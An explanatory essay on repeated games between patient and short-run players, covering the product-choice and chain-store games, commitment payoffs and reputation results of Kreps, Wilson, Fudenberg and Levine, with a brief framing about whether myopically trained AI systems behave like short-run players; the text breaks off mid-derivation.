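# Short-run players facing long-run players in repeated games, and what this implies for myopic AI systems

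## Patient players, myopic players and the value of commitment

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game the same choice recurs, so what a player does today can change how others behave tomorrow. In many repeated games, one side has a longer-term stake than the other. A restaurant stays on its street for decades while most of its diners come once. A chain store defends its markets for years against rivals who each decide only whether to enter one of them. Economists call the side that stays and values the future almost as much as the present a long-run or patient player. The side that cares only about the current round is a short-run or myopic player.

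Since the 1980s, game theorists have worked out what patient and myopic players can expect to earn when they face each other in repeated games. Much of that work uses the commitment payoff, which is what the patient player would earn if it could publicly bind itself to the action of its choice before the other side responded. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved that a sufficiently patient player gets close to this payoff without binding itself, provided its opponents see some chance that it is the kind of player who always takes that action.

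The same imbalance may arise with AI systems. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a scoring rule assigns a number called reward, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the reward covers only one answer or one short task, the resulting system might decide as the one-time diner does, considering only what its present choice earns. The people who use the system, or other AI agents that deal with it, may have plans that run for months and may meet the same system or copies of it thousands of times. It is not obvious that such training produces a short-run player. If it does, the old results about patient players and their short-run opponents suggest what a far-sighted party could gain from dealing with the system.

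### The product-choice game

*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) introduces its subject with the product-choice game, a small example that illustrates most of the theory. A firm chooses high or low effort, and a customer, who buys once, chooses a premium or a basic product. Each cell below gives the firm's payoff and then the customer's.

| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
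| **Firm makes high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm's payoff is 2 higher from a premium sale than from a basic sale, and high effort lowers its payoff by 1 whichever product the customer buys. The customer prefers the premium product only if the firm exerts high effort.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it believes the other player will do. The firm's best response is low effort whatever the customer buys, because it earns 3 instead of 2 if the customer buys premium and 1 instead of 0 if the customer buys basic. Economists call such an action strictly dominant. The customer's best response depends on the firm's effort. Premium is better if effort is high (3 instead of 2), and basic is better if effort is low (1 instead of 0).

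A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium of a single round here is low effort with the basic product, because low effort always gives the firm a higher payoff and a customer who expects low effort buys basic. Both sides end up with 1, although high effort with the premium product would have given the firm 2 and the customer 3.

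The obstacle is that the customer has to order before she sees how much effort the firm makes. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) explains that the analysis is the same whether the firm acts after the customer or at the same moment, since neither can react to the other's choice. If she could see the effort first, she would buy the premium product when effort was high, and the firm would have a reason to provide it. A promise of high effort does not help, because she knows that once she has ordered the premium product, the firm still earns 3 from low effort and only 2 from high effort.

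Let p be the probability the customer gives to high effort. Buying premium earns her 3p on average, and buying basic earns her 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so premium is better when p is above one half. At p = 0.6 she buys premium because it earns 1.8 and basic earns 1.6, while at p = 0.4 she buys basic because it earns 1.4 and premium earns 1.2. At p = 0.5 both earn 1.5 and she is indifferent. The firm can therefore influence her choice only by changing p.

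### Repetition and patience

Now suppose the firm plays this game every day, with no last day. A single round is called the stage game, and the whole sequence of rounds is the repeated game. Customers can see what the firm did on earlier days (economists call this perfect monitoring), so the firm may give up something today to influence what later customers expect.

Whether that is worth doing depends on the firm's discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff next period is worth now. A payoff two periods away counts for δ², one three periods away for δ³, and so on. To keep long sequences comparable with a single round, economists multiply the total by 1 − δ:

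average payoff = (1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the payoff in the first period, u₁ the payoff in the next, and so on. A firm that earns 2 every day then has an average payoff of exactly 2.

Suppose a firm makes high effort for one day while the customer, expecting low effort, buys basic. The firm earns 0 that day. If all later customers buy premium and the firm keeps its effort high, it earns 2 a day for ever after, and its average payoff is 2δ. Low effort and basic sales would have given it 1, so high effort is better if δ is above one half. The average rises with patience, from 1.8 at δ = 0.9 to 1.98 at δ = 0.99. If customers take ten days to start buying premium instead of one, the average is 2 × δ¹⁰. That is about 1.81 at δ = 0.99, still far better than 1, but only about 0.70 at δ = 0.9, where the firm would do better with low effort.

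Patience in this sense depends partly on how often the game repeats. A firm that discounts money at 5% a year has a discount factor of about 0.95 if it meets one customer a year, and about 0.9999 if it meets one every day. An ordinary business can therefore be extremely patient in the technical sense because its rounds are short.

### Who counts as short-run

The customer in the example buys once and leaves. This is the usual set-up. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020), for example, a patient player faces a new opponent in every period, forever, and each opponent plays only once. But other kinds of player can behave the same way. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, defines the short-run player as either a series of one-period players or one very impatient player. A third kind is a member of a large crowd, such as one anonymous subscriber among millions. She may stay for years and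 care a lot about next year, but nothing she does alone will change how the firm treats her then.

All three buyers make the same decision for different reasons. A one-time buyer has no later payoffs. A buyer with a discount factor of 0 has later payoffs but gives them no weight. The subscriber in the crowd gives them full weight, but they are the same whichever product she picks today, so they don't affect her choice. Each buyer therefore plays the stage game, choosing the best response to what the firm will probably do now. This is why game theorists use a single "player 2" to refer to the whole line of customers, which Mailath describes as a standard abuse of language.

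The equivalence is not exact. Unlike a player with a discount factor of 0, a very impatient player may still change her choice because of future payoffs if she is nearly indifferent today. Suppose a customer believes that high effort is 60% likely, so that premium is worth 0.2 more to her today. Her payoffs range from 0 to 3, so promises or threats about later rounds can be worth at most 3δ to her, compared with a present gain of (1 − δ) × 0.2. If δ is below about 0.06, she buys premium whatever the firm says about the future. If she thought high effort was only 51% likely, premium would be worth only 0.02 more today, and a much smaller δ could be enough to change her choice.

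Information can also separate the cases. A diner learns something about the kitchen's effort from her meal, but Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, note that this is irrelevant if she never comes back and does not tell the next diner. A single diner who returned every night with a discount factor of 0 would remember last night's meal and use it to judge tonight's. A member of the crowd is short-run only while the firm does not treat her according to her own record. If it starts to, her choices affect how it treats her later, so she stops behaving myopically. When several short-run players act in the same round, their choices may also affect one another, so Samuelson (2012), in *Reputations*, replaces the one customer's best response with a Nash equilibrium among all the short-run players of that round.

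A short-run player can still understand the firm's motives perfectly, predict its effort correctly and care about consequences that arrive within the round. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. In their example, a patient player faces a new opponent in every round. If the two choose at the same time, or if the newcomer chooses second, the newcomer always cheats, so the patient player does too. If the newcomer chooses first, cooperation can last forever, because the patient player can punish cheating within the round and avoids cheating because later newcomers are watching. Two patient players can cooperate whatever the order of moves.

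So a short-run player can respond to an immediate punishment, but she will not accept a lower payoff now to improve the next round. A long-lived customer might refuse the premium product for a month, even while expecting high effort, to force better terms, but a short-run customer never would. Fudenberg and colleagues express this as the constraint that, in every period of any equilibrium, the short-run players play best responses of the stage game.

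### Calculating the commitment payoff

Imagine that the firm could install a machine, visible to everyone, that forces it to make high effort. The customer would see it and buy premium, and the firm would earn 2. A machine that forced low effort would lead her to buy basic and earn the firm 1. The firm would choose the first machine, so its commitment payoff from a fixed action is 2, twice what it gets in the one-shot equilibrium. Economists also call this the Stackelberg payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves first and the others follow. As a formula,

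commitment payoff = max over a₁ of [ min over a₂ in B(a₁) of u₁(a₁, a₂) ]

Here a₁ is the action the patient player commits to, B(a₁) is the set of the short-run player's best responses to a₁, and u₁ is the patient player's payoff. The minimum matters only when the short-run player has several best responses, in which case she is assumed to pick the one that gives the patient player the lowest payoff.

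The firm can earn still more by committing to a random choice of effort. The customer buys premium as soon as high effort is more than 50% likely, so a machine that forces high effort every round gives her more than she requires, and high effort costs the firm 1 per round. Suppose the machine makes high effort with probability p, and the customer knows p but not the result of today's draw. If p is above one half, she buys premium and the firm earns 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p. If p is below one half, she buys basic and the firm earns 1 − p.

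| Probability of high effort | Customer buys | Firm's average payoff | Customer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | basic | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | basic | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 50% | either | 0.5 if basic, 2.5 if premium | 1.5 |
| 51% | premium | 2.49 | 1.53 |
| two thirds | premium | 2.33 | 2 |
| 100% | premium | 2 | 3 |

The firm's payoff rises towards 2.5 as the probability of high effort falls towards one half, so economists give 2.5 as its commitment payoff when it may randomise. At exactly 50:50 the customer is indifferent. The firm earns 2.5 if she buys premium but only 0.5 if she buys basic, and the formula counts the worse case. So 2.5 is a limit, which the firm can get as close to as it likes by choosing high effort slightly more than half the time.

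A random commitment is harder to check than a fixed one. A single day of low effort proves that a firm has broken a commitment to constant high effort, but it is consistent with a commitment to high effort 51% of the time, so customers could detect a violation of the random commitment only by counting over many days. Moving from certain high effort to almost 50:50 also raises the firm's payoff by 0.5 and lowers the customer's by 1.5, though she still does better than the 1 she would get with no commitment.

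The last fact is specific to that game. In the chain-store game, with Samuelson's payoffs, a store earns 5 and its rival 0 if the rival stays out of the market. If the rival enters, each earns 2 if the store accepts the competition, and each loses 1 if the store starts a price war. The store does better to accept entry once it happens, and a rival who foresees this enters. If the store could commit to fighting, the rival would stay out. The store's commitment payoff is therefore 5 instead of 2, and it never has to fight a price war. The rival gets 0 instead of 2.

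## What a patient player can get when its motives are known

Without a machine to bind it, the firm can only choose its effort each day, and customers must guess that effort from its past behaviour and what it stands to gain. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out which average payoffs a patient player can earn in equilibrium when customers know its payoffs exactly. Their result is a version of the folk theorem.

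The original theorem concerns games in which every player is patient. Each player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Roughly, any combination of average payoffs that the stage game can produce is possible in equilibrium if each player gets more than its floor. Patient players can sustain these payoffs by threatening one another with long punishments and rewarding one another for carrying them out.

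### What changes when one side is short-run

A short-run player always plays a best response in the stage game, because threats and rewards in later rounds do not influence it. This lowers the patient player's maximum payoff and can also raise its minimum payoff.

The firm's highest possible average payoff would be larger if it faced one equally patient customer. She could accept low effort on almost two days in three and still buy premium every day. She would average a little over 1, which is more than she would get if the firm punished a refusal with permanent low effort, and the firm would average almost 2.67. A short-run customer never accepts this, because she buys basic on any day when she expects low effort.

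Fudenberg and colleagues use a game to illustrate the lowest payoff a patient player can be held to. One of the short-run player's actions gives the patient player −2. It also gives the short-run player −1, and she has another action that always gives her 2, so she never uses the harmful one. A patient opponent could threaten to use it and hold the patient player to −2. A short-run opponent can hold the patient player to 0 but no lower, provided the patient player responds well.

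Even that milder punishment needs the patient player's help. The short-run player chooses it only if she thinks the patient player is at least 50% likely to take an action that lowers its payoff by 1. While the punishment lasts, the patient player earns −½ or less on average, which is below its floor. It takes part only because doing so leads to better rounds later, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient enough player will take part.

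In the product-choice game the floor is 1, because the firm can make low effort every day and earn 1 even if every customer buys basic, which is the worst they can do to it. No equilibrium can give the firm less, however patient or impatient it is.

### How the threat of losing customers sustains high effort

Suppose customers buy premium as long as the firm has never made low effort. After a single day of low effort, all later customers buy basic and the firm makes low effort for ever. If the firm keeps its effort high, it earns 2 a day. If it cheats today, it earns 3 today and 1 on every later day, so its average payoff is

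3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ

High effort is at least as good as cheating when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, which means δ ≥ ½. Cheating lowers the average payoff from 2 to 1.2 at δ = 0.9 and raises it to 2.2 at δ = 0.4.

The threat is credible because low effort and basic sales are the equilibrium of a single round, so neither side gains by abandoning the punishment. Customers need no extra incentive to buy premium when they expect high effort, because it is then their best response.

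The threat fails if everyone knows which day is the last. The firm makes low effort on that day whatever has happened before, so nothing it does the day before can affect what the last customer buys. It therefore makes low effort that day too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. Mailath and Samuelson note that low effort with basic sales on every day is the only equilibrium of this kind, however many days there are.

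When the game has no last day, the firm's equilibrium payoff can also be anything from 1 to 2 once δ reaches ½, according to Mailath. The simplest way to get 1.5 is to toss a coin that everyone sees before the first day. Heads starts the high-effort arrangement, and tails starts low effort with basic sales forever. Changing the odds gives any other average payoff between 1 and 2.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that the firm and its customers do not need the coin if the firm is patient enough. Each day, customers add up what the firm has earned so far above 1 a day. They compare this with what a firm on course for the target would have earned above 1 a day by the end of that day, discounting both totals. While the firm is behind, it makes high effort and they buy premium. While it is ahead, it makes low effort and they buy basic. With a target of 1.5 and δ = 0.9, high effort on the first day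 puts the firm ahead, and one day of basic sales puts it back on course. If it cheats on the first day, it gets further ahead and three days of basic sales follow. Cheating gets it the extra money sooner but does not raise its average payoff.

### Why almost-even odds do not pay

The firm's commitment payoff, from binding itself to high effort slightly more than half the time, was 2.5. What customers see determines whether a patient firm can earn that much without binding itself.

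Suppose the firm decides its effort by tossing a coin each morning, and customers can inspect the coin afterwards. They can then tell whether low effort was due to tails or to the firm ignoring heads. If they abandon the firm only when it ignores heads, it can earn 2.5. When the coin comes up heads, the firm would gain 1 that day by cheating and lose 1.5 on every later day, so it follows the coin whenever δ is at least 0.4. At exactly 50:50, customers don't mind which product they buy, so an equilibrium can have them all buy premium.

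Usually customers can see only the effort itself. In that case the firm can't earn more than 2 at any discount factor below 1. To see why, let v be the firm's highest equilibrium payoff, and take an equilibrium that gives it v. There are two possibilities for the first day:

- The firm makes high effort with some probability. Then it must be willing to make high effort, which earns at most 2 today and leads to a future worth at most v. So v ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δv, which simplifies to v ≤ 2.
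- The firm is certain to make low effort. Customers foresee this and buy basic, so it earns 1 today and v ≤ (1 − δ) + δv, which simplifies to v ≤ 1.

The firm's payoff is limited because it must be willing to take every action it mixes. Low effort earns it 1 more than high effort that day, so it will mix evenly only if customers treat it worse after low effort, by exactly enough to cancel the gain. At δ = 0.9, if its future after high effort is worth 2, its future after low effort must be worth about 1.89. Low effort comes up half the time, so the firm repeatedly suffers this worse treatment. It ends up with 2, the same as a firm that always makes high effort, while its customers get less on the days when it mixes.

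A patient player can still gain by mixing its actions. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, the short-run player takes the action that the patient player wants only if she is unsure what it will do. If she is certain of either of its two actions, it earns 0. When she takes the action it wants, it earns 4 from one of its own actions and 2 from the other, so committing to a 50:50 mix would earn it 3. Without commitment, and with only its actions visible, its best equilibrium payoff is 2. In general, a patient player in this position can earn at most what it gets from the worst action in its mix, with the mix chosen to make that worst payoff as high as possible.

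A player that gives every period exactly equal weight is an exception, because no finite run of days affects its payoff. Customers can buy basic whenever the firm's average payoff so far is above 2.5 a day, and the share of days on which they punish an honest firm this way shrinks toward zero. So the firm can earn 2.5 at δ = 1, but only 2 at δ = 0.9999.

### What noisy observation costs

A diner sees the meal but not the kitchen's effort, and a careful kitchen sometimes produces a bad meal. Suppose each day's meal is good with probability r after high effort and with a lower probability s after low effort, and that later customers know whether past meals were good or bad. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring.

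Customers now have to react to bad meals, since otherwise the firm would never exert high effort. But an honest firm also serves bad meals sometimes, so it sometimes loses business undeservedly. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) calculates this loss for a game of the same kind, and the same steps work for the restaurant.

Let v again be the firm's best equilibrium payoff, and suppose that today it makes high effort and sells the premium product. Let G be the value of its future after a good meal and B the value after a bad one. Then

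v = 2(1 − δ) + δ[rG + (1 − r)B]

Low effort would earn 1 more today, which counts for 1 − δ in the average. It would also make a bad meal more likely by r − s, which costs δ(r − s)(G − B). The firm makes high effort only if this cost is at least as large as the gain, so

G − B ≥ (1 − δ) / [δ(r − s)]

The best equilibrium for the firm sets G as high as possible, at v, and makes the drop after a bad meal no larger than it has to be. Putting these values into the formula for v gives

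v = 2(1 − δ) + δv − (1 − δ)(1 − r)/(r − s)

and therefore

v = 2 − (1 − r)/(r − s)

With r = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the loss is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the firm's best payoff is 1.75. The formula doesn't include the discount factor δ, so patience doesn't reduce the loss. Patience only affects whether the arrangement is possible. The firm's future payoff after a bad meal can't be below the floor of 1, which here requires δ to be at least about 0.77 instead of 0.5.

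For example, at δ = 0.9, customers could use a public random draw to abandon the firm for good with probability 37% after each bad meal. An honest firm has a bad meal one day in ten, so it loses its customers after 27 days on average. At δ = 0.99, a probability of about 3.4% is enough to keep the firm honest, and it loses its customers after about 297 days on average. But a more patient firm also cares more about the days after its customers leave, and its average payoff is 1.75 in both cases.

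How much the firm loses depends on what kind of mistakes the signal produces:

| Good meal after high effort | Good meal after low effort | Firm's best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 99% | 50% | 1.98 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.75 |
| 90% | 70% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 1 |

In both the top and bottom rows, high effort makes a good meal 50 percentage points more likely, but the payoffs are at opposite ends of the range. When high effort always produces a good meal, a bad meal proves that the firm cheated, so customers never punish an honest firm. If high effort produces a good meal only half the time, a good meal still proves honesty, but a bad one proves little, and an honest firm would be punished half the time. In the last two rows, low effort with basic sales is the only equilibrium at every discount factor.

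Two patient players can avoid nearly all of this loss, because they can punish one side by shifting payoff to the other, even when bad luck triggered the punishment. A customer who never returns can't collect such a transfer, so when customers stop buying premium, the lost value goes to no one. *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) shows more generally that a patient player facing short-run players can usually earn more in its best equilibrium when they see its actions than when they don't. An earlier working paper, *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989), notes that noise causes no loss if the patient player's best payoff comes from an action it would choose anyway, because then nobody needs to check on it. The loss also shrinks to zero as the signal becomes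 exact.

Shorter rounds make a player more patient, but under noisy observation they may not help, because each round also carries less information. In Fudenberg and Levine's 2005 paper, customers check an ongoing process more and more often. Suppose complaints arrive about once a month under high effort and five times a month under low effort. With the restaurant's payoffs and a low enough interest rate, the firm's best payoff approaches 1.75 as the checks become more frequent. If customers watch for letters of praise instead, the firm ends up with 1. On most days no letter arrives even at an honest firm, so customers who punished its absence would be punishing almost all the time.

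The firm's payoff also falls back to 1 if customers watch a constantly fluctuating total, such as sales, and effort changes its average but not its variability. If low effort makes the total more variable, extreme values become strong evidence of cheating, and a patient enough firm can get close to 2.

### Many equilibria, and no way to choose

When customers see effort directly, a patient firm's equilibrium payoff can be anywhere from 1 to 2. Noise in what they see can lower the highest payoff, but the lowest stays at 1. Low effort with basic sales every day is an equilibrium however patient the firm is, at δ = 0.9999 as well as at δ = 0.1.

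Mailath and Samuelson observe that the game after any history is identical to the game at the start, so customers have no theoretical reason to expect more from a firm with a ten-year record of high effort than from a new one. In some equilibria they do expect more, but in others they ignore the record, so the firm gains nothing by adding to it.

Fudenberg and colleagues don't claim to know which equilibrium the players will reach. For games with a single patient player, they suggest that player's preferred equilibrium as a natural candidate, and they find some support for this in models where the short-run players are slightly unsure of its motives. But when everyone knows the firm's payoffs, the firm may still earn 1 however patient it is.

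## How a reputation gives the patient player its commitment payoff

A patient firm can count on a payoff of nearly 2 if customers think there is a small chance that it puts in high effort every day whatever happens. Game theorists discovered this while working on a puzzle about chain stores.

### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten posed the puzzle in 1978. A store plays the chain-store game in, say, 20 towns, one after another, against a different local rival in each. Later rivals see whether the store accepted or fought earlier entrants. The store wants the highest total payoff over all 20 towns.

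The payoffs below are example numbers that follow the scaling Kreps and Wilson (1982) use for this game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*.

| | Store's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Rival enters, store accepts | 0 | ½ |
| Rival enters, store fights | −1 | −½ |

A rival that enters earns, on average, ½ minus the probability of a price war, so it stays out if it thinks a price war is more than 50% likely.

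Fighting the first rival or two does not deter the rest when the last town is known, just as the threat of losing customers did not work when the last day was known. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals to deter, so the store accepts competition there, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town. In the only equilibrium without empty threats, all 20 rivals enter and the store earns nothing, although it would earn 40 if it could commit to fighting.

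The conclusion looks wrong to most people. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) imagines a chain store in 1,000 towns that has fought each of the first 100 entrants. According to the theory, the next rival should still enter, even though the theory's prediction has failed 100 times in a row.

### How a 1% doubt keeps rivals out

Kreps and Wilson, like Milgrom and Roberts (1982) in a companion article, resolved the paradox by dropping the assumption that rivals are certain of the store's payoffs. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the store is "strong", meaning it prefers a price war to accepting competition and therefore always fights. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs in the table. The store's reputation is the probability that the rivals assign to it being strong.

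If rivals expected a weak store to accept every entrant, a single price war would convince them that the store was strong, and they would stay out from then on. So a weak store now has a reason to fight, at least while many towns remain.

Kreps and Wilson worked out when it does so by starting from the last town. The last rival enters unless the store's reputation is at least ½, because only a strong store will fight there. In the second-to-last town, a weak store with a lower reputation fights just often enough that a price war would raise its reputation to exactly ½, which leaves the last rival indifferent about entering. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, the total chance of a price war in that town is then the store's reputation divided by ½. Entry is profitable only if that chance is below 50%, which requires a reputation below ¼. In the town before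 that, the threshold is ⅛. In general, the rival in the nth town from the end stays out if the store's reputation is above (½)ⁿ.

With a reputation of 1%, the seventh rival from the end stays out because 1% is above (½)⁷, which is about 0.8%. The sixth from the end enters because 1% is below (½)⁶, which is about 1.6%. So only the last six rivals ever enter, however many towns there are. The table shows what happens if each of those six enters and the store fights every entrant.

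| Rival, counting from the end | Store's reputation | Chance of a price war | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th or earlier | 1% | 100% | stays out |
| 7th | 1% | 64% | stays out |
| 6th | 1% | 32% | enters |
| 5th | 3.1% | 50% | indifferent |
| 4th | 6.3% | 50% | indifferent |
| 3rd | 12.5% | 50% | indifferent |
| 2nd | 25% | 50% | indifferent |
| Last | 50% | 50% | indifferent |

In the last few towns, a weak store is also indifferent between fighting and accepting an entrant. Fighting costs it 1, but the next rival then stays out half the time, and the store gains 2 when that happens. If it accepts an entrant, it reveals that it is weak and all remaining rivals enter.

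With 1,000 towns, at least 994 rivals stay out and the store earns almost 2 per town. If the rivals were certain it was weak, it would earn 0. Cutting the chance of a strong store to one in a thousand only raises the maximum number of entrants from six to nine.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that a reputation can matter even if every rival knows that the store is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. The store may then fight one rival to keep up its reputation with the others. The store can also give later towns less weight. With these payoffs, a weak store gives in to the first entrant only if its discount factor is below one third.

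Kreps and Wilson rule out some strange beliefs by assuming that fighting never lowers a store's reputation. Without this assumption, if there are two towns and rivals think the store is strong with probability ⅔, there is an equilibrium in which even a strong store accepts the first entrant, because the second rival would treat a price war as a sign of weakness.

The result also depends on the kind of doubt. For example, a small chance that the store always accepts competition would not deter anyone. Wolitzky cites a 1986 theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin showing that, in games among patient players, a well-chosen form of doubt can support almost any payoff above the one-shot equilibrium payoff. If results varied this much with the assumed doubt, reputation would explain very little, because nobody knows exactly what rivals or customers suspect.

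### A guarantee for every equilibrium

Levine and Fudenberg got around this problem in 1989 by looking for a payoff that the patient player can be sure of in every equilibrium, whatever else the short-run players may suspect. They did not try to describe the equilibria themselves.

In their model, a patient player faces a new short-run player every period, forever. The two choose simultaneously from finite sets of actions, and each short-run player sees all earlier play. The patient player may be the normal type, which has the ordinary payoffs of the game, or a commitment type, which always follows one fixed strategy. Only the patient player knows its type. Let a\* be the single action the normal type would most like to commit to, u\* the commitment payoff from that action, and μ\* the probability short-run players initially assign to the type that always takes a\*.

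If μ\* is above zero, then for every ε > 0 there is a discount factor δ̄ < 1 such that, whenever δ > δ̄, the normal type's average payoff is at least u\* − ε in every Nash equilibrium.

Manea gives a version with an explicit bound:

average payoff ≥ δᴷ u\* + (1 − δᴷ) u_min

Here u_min is the lowest payoff the patient player can get in a period when it takes a\*. K is a whole number that depends on μ\* and the stage-game payoffs, but not on δ.

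### Counting the doubts

The proof works by counting how many customers could buy the basic product from a firm that makes high effort every day in the product-choice game. Suppose customers initially believe there is a 1% chance that the firm is a type that always makes high effort.

Let x be the probability that today's customer gives to high effort, counting every reason the firm might have for making it. The committed type makes high effort for certain, so if customers then see high effort, Bayes' rule gives

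new reputation = old reputation / x

where reputation now means the probability that the firm is this committed type. If x was 40%, for example, a reputation of 1% rises to 2.5%. Since x is never more than 1, the firm's reputation cannot fall while it keeps making high effort.

A customer buys basic only if x is ½ or less. So whenever a customer buys basic and the firm makes high effort anyway, the firm's reputation at least doubles. Starting from 1%, it can double at most six times, to 64%, because a seventh doubling would take it above 100%. The firm therefore loses at most six premium sales, in any equilibrium and at any discount factor.

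In the worst case, the firm earns 0 on each of the first six days and 2 on every later day, so its average payoff is 2δ⁶, which is 1.88 at δ = 0.99. A normal firm could always follow this plan, so its equilibrium strategy must earn at least that much. Otherwise, the firm would switch to the plan.

The proof for other games is the same, with a different threshold in place of ½. Because the short-run player has finitely many actions, there is some probability q below 1 such that she responds to a\* as if it were certain whenever she thinks it more than q likely. The number of periods in which she might do something else is at most

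K = ln μ\* / ln q

rounded down. For the firm this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.5, or about 6.6, which gives six.

The next table shows the guaranteed payoff 2δᴷ for different initial doubts.

| Initial chance of the committed type | Most premium sales lost | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
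| One in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

Two of the values at δ = 0.9 are below 1, a payoff the firm can get anyway by making low effort every day, so the theorem adds nothing in those cases. For any fixed discount factor, the guarantee disappears as the initial chance of a committed firm goes to zero, but slowly, because K grows only with the logarithm of the odds. At δ = 0.999, that chance can be a thousand times smaller than 1 − δ and the firm still gets 98% of its commitment payoff.

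The argument depends on a fixed number of bad periods having little effect on a patient player's overall payoff. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) analyses a setting where even a very patient player has no guarantee that taking the commitment action now will often bring favourable responses later, so counting the periods in which short-run players doubt the commitment doesn't establish the result. Reputation still secures the commitment payoff if the player's effective discount factor is high enough for some equilibrium to sustain the action and the short-run players' beliefs satisfy an extra restriction.

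### Why other suspicions don't matter

Customers may think it likely that the firm will do something else, such as make high effort only on even days, or make high effort for three years and then stop. Mailath notes that the guarantee survives such suspicions as long as customers give some probability to constant high effort.

The counting argument explains why. Customers who are sure that the firm will stop after three years buy basic on the first day of the fourth year. If the firm makes high effort that day, they must abandon that belief, and the probability of the committed type at least doubles. However many such beliefs customers hold, the firm can lose only six premium sales to them in total, and a loss after three years matters less than one on the first day.

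In simple cases the firm does better than the guarantee. Mailath considers equilibria in which the normal firm never randomises and customers think the firm must be either the normal or the committed type. Either the normal firm always makes high effort and earns 2, or there is a first day when customers expect it to make low effort. If it makes high effort on that day, customers conclude that it is the committed type and buy premium from then on. It loses at most one sale, so its payoff is at least 2δ, or 1.98 at δ = 0.99. Low effort on every day is therefore no longer an equilibrium for a patient firm, because it would earn 1 and could earn 2δ by making high effort from the first day. The firm can lose as many as six sales only in more complicated equilibria, in which its behaviour reveals its type gradually.

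The theorem also doesn't require a full equilibrium. Wolitzky points out that it is enough for each customer to best-respond to some strategy the normal firm might use, and for the firm to best-respond to those customers. The firm and its customers don't have to agree on which equilibrium they are playing.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee sets a minimum for the firm's payoff but puts few limits on its behaviour. In one equilibrium, a normal firm makes low effort on the first day. Customers expect this and buy basic, so the firm earns 1. Its low effort reveals that it isn't the committed type, so its reputation falls to zero. From the second day, customers buy premium and the firm makes high effort, because they would buy basic forever if it cheated. Its average payoff is 1 + δ, or 1.99 at δ = 0.99, which is more than the 1.98 it would get by imitating the committed type.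 So being able to imitate a committed type can raise the firm's minimum payoff even in an equilibrium where it never imitates one.

Customers also don't have to become convinced that the firm is committed. In another equilibrium, both the normal and the committed type make high effort every day. Customers expect high effort with certainty, so seeing it teaches them nothing about the firm's type. They buy premium every day, and after ten years the firm's reputation is still 1%. The proof shows that customers come to expect high effort, but they may still think the firm makes it only because it fears losing their business.

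Wolitzky adds that a normal firm may do better by occasionally departing from its commitment action than by always taking it. When customers observe effort imperfectly, these departures eventually use up its reputation.

### When customers see only the meal

If diners see only whether past meals were good, a firm that always makes high effort can lose reputation through bad luck. Suppose again that a meal is good with probability 90% after high effort and 50% after low effort. A firm has a reputation of 10%, and diners expect a normal firm to make low effort. After a good meal its reputation rises to about 17%, and after a bad one it falls to about 2%. The counting argument fails because reputation no longer rises after every meal. But a firm that makes high effort serves a good meal 90% of the time, so its reputation rises to about 15% on average.

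Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the theorem to cases where customers see only noisy signals of the patient player's strategy, using the mathematics of quantities that fluctuate but rise on average. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, gave a shorter proof with explicit bounds by measuring how wrong the customers' predictions are.

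The measure is relative entropy, which can be thought of as expected surprise:

surprise = sum over outcomes y of p(y) × ln[ p(y) / q(y) ]

Here p(y) is the true probability of an outcome and q(y) is the probability that customers give it. The sum is zero if their prediction is right and positive otherwise. For example, customers might see effort and give high effort a probability of one half. If the firm is certain to choose high effort, their surprise is ln 2, or about 0.69.

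Mailath and Samuelson set out the proof in full, and it has three steps:

1. Customers give 1% probability to the committed type. So whatever sequence of meals a committed firm might produce, they think it at least 1/100 as likely as it really is for such a firm. Their surprise over the whole sequence is therefore at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however long the sequence is.
2. The surprise over the whole sequence equals the sum of the expected daily surprises. A firm that always makes high effort therefore faces customers whose daily surprises add up to no more than 4.6 over its entire life.
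3. A customer buys basic only if she thinks high effort is at most 50% likely, and in that case her expected surprise is above some critical level. Dividing 4.6 by the critical level gives the largest number of premium sales that the firm can expect to lose.

Each lost sale costs the firm 2, so its average payoff is at least

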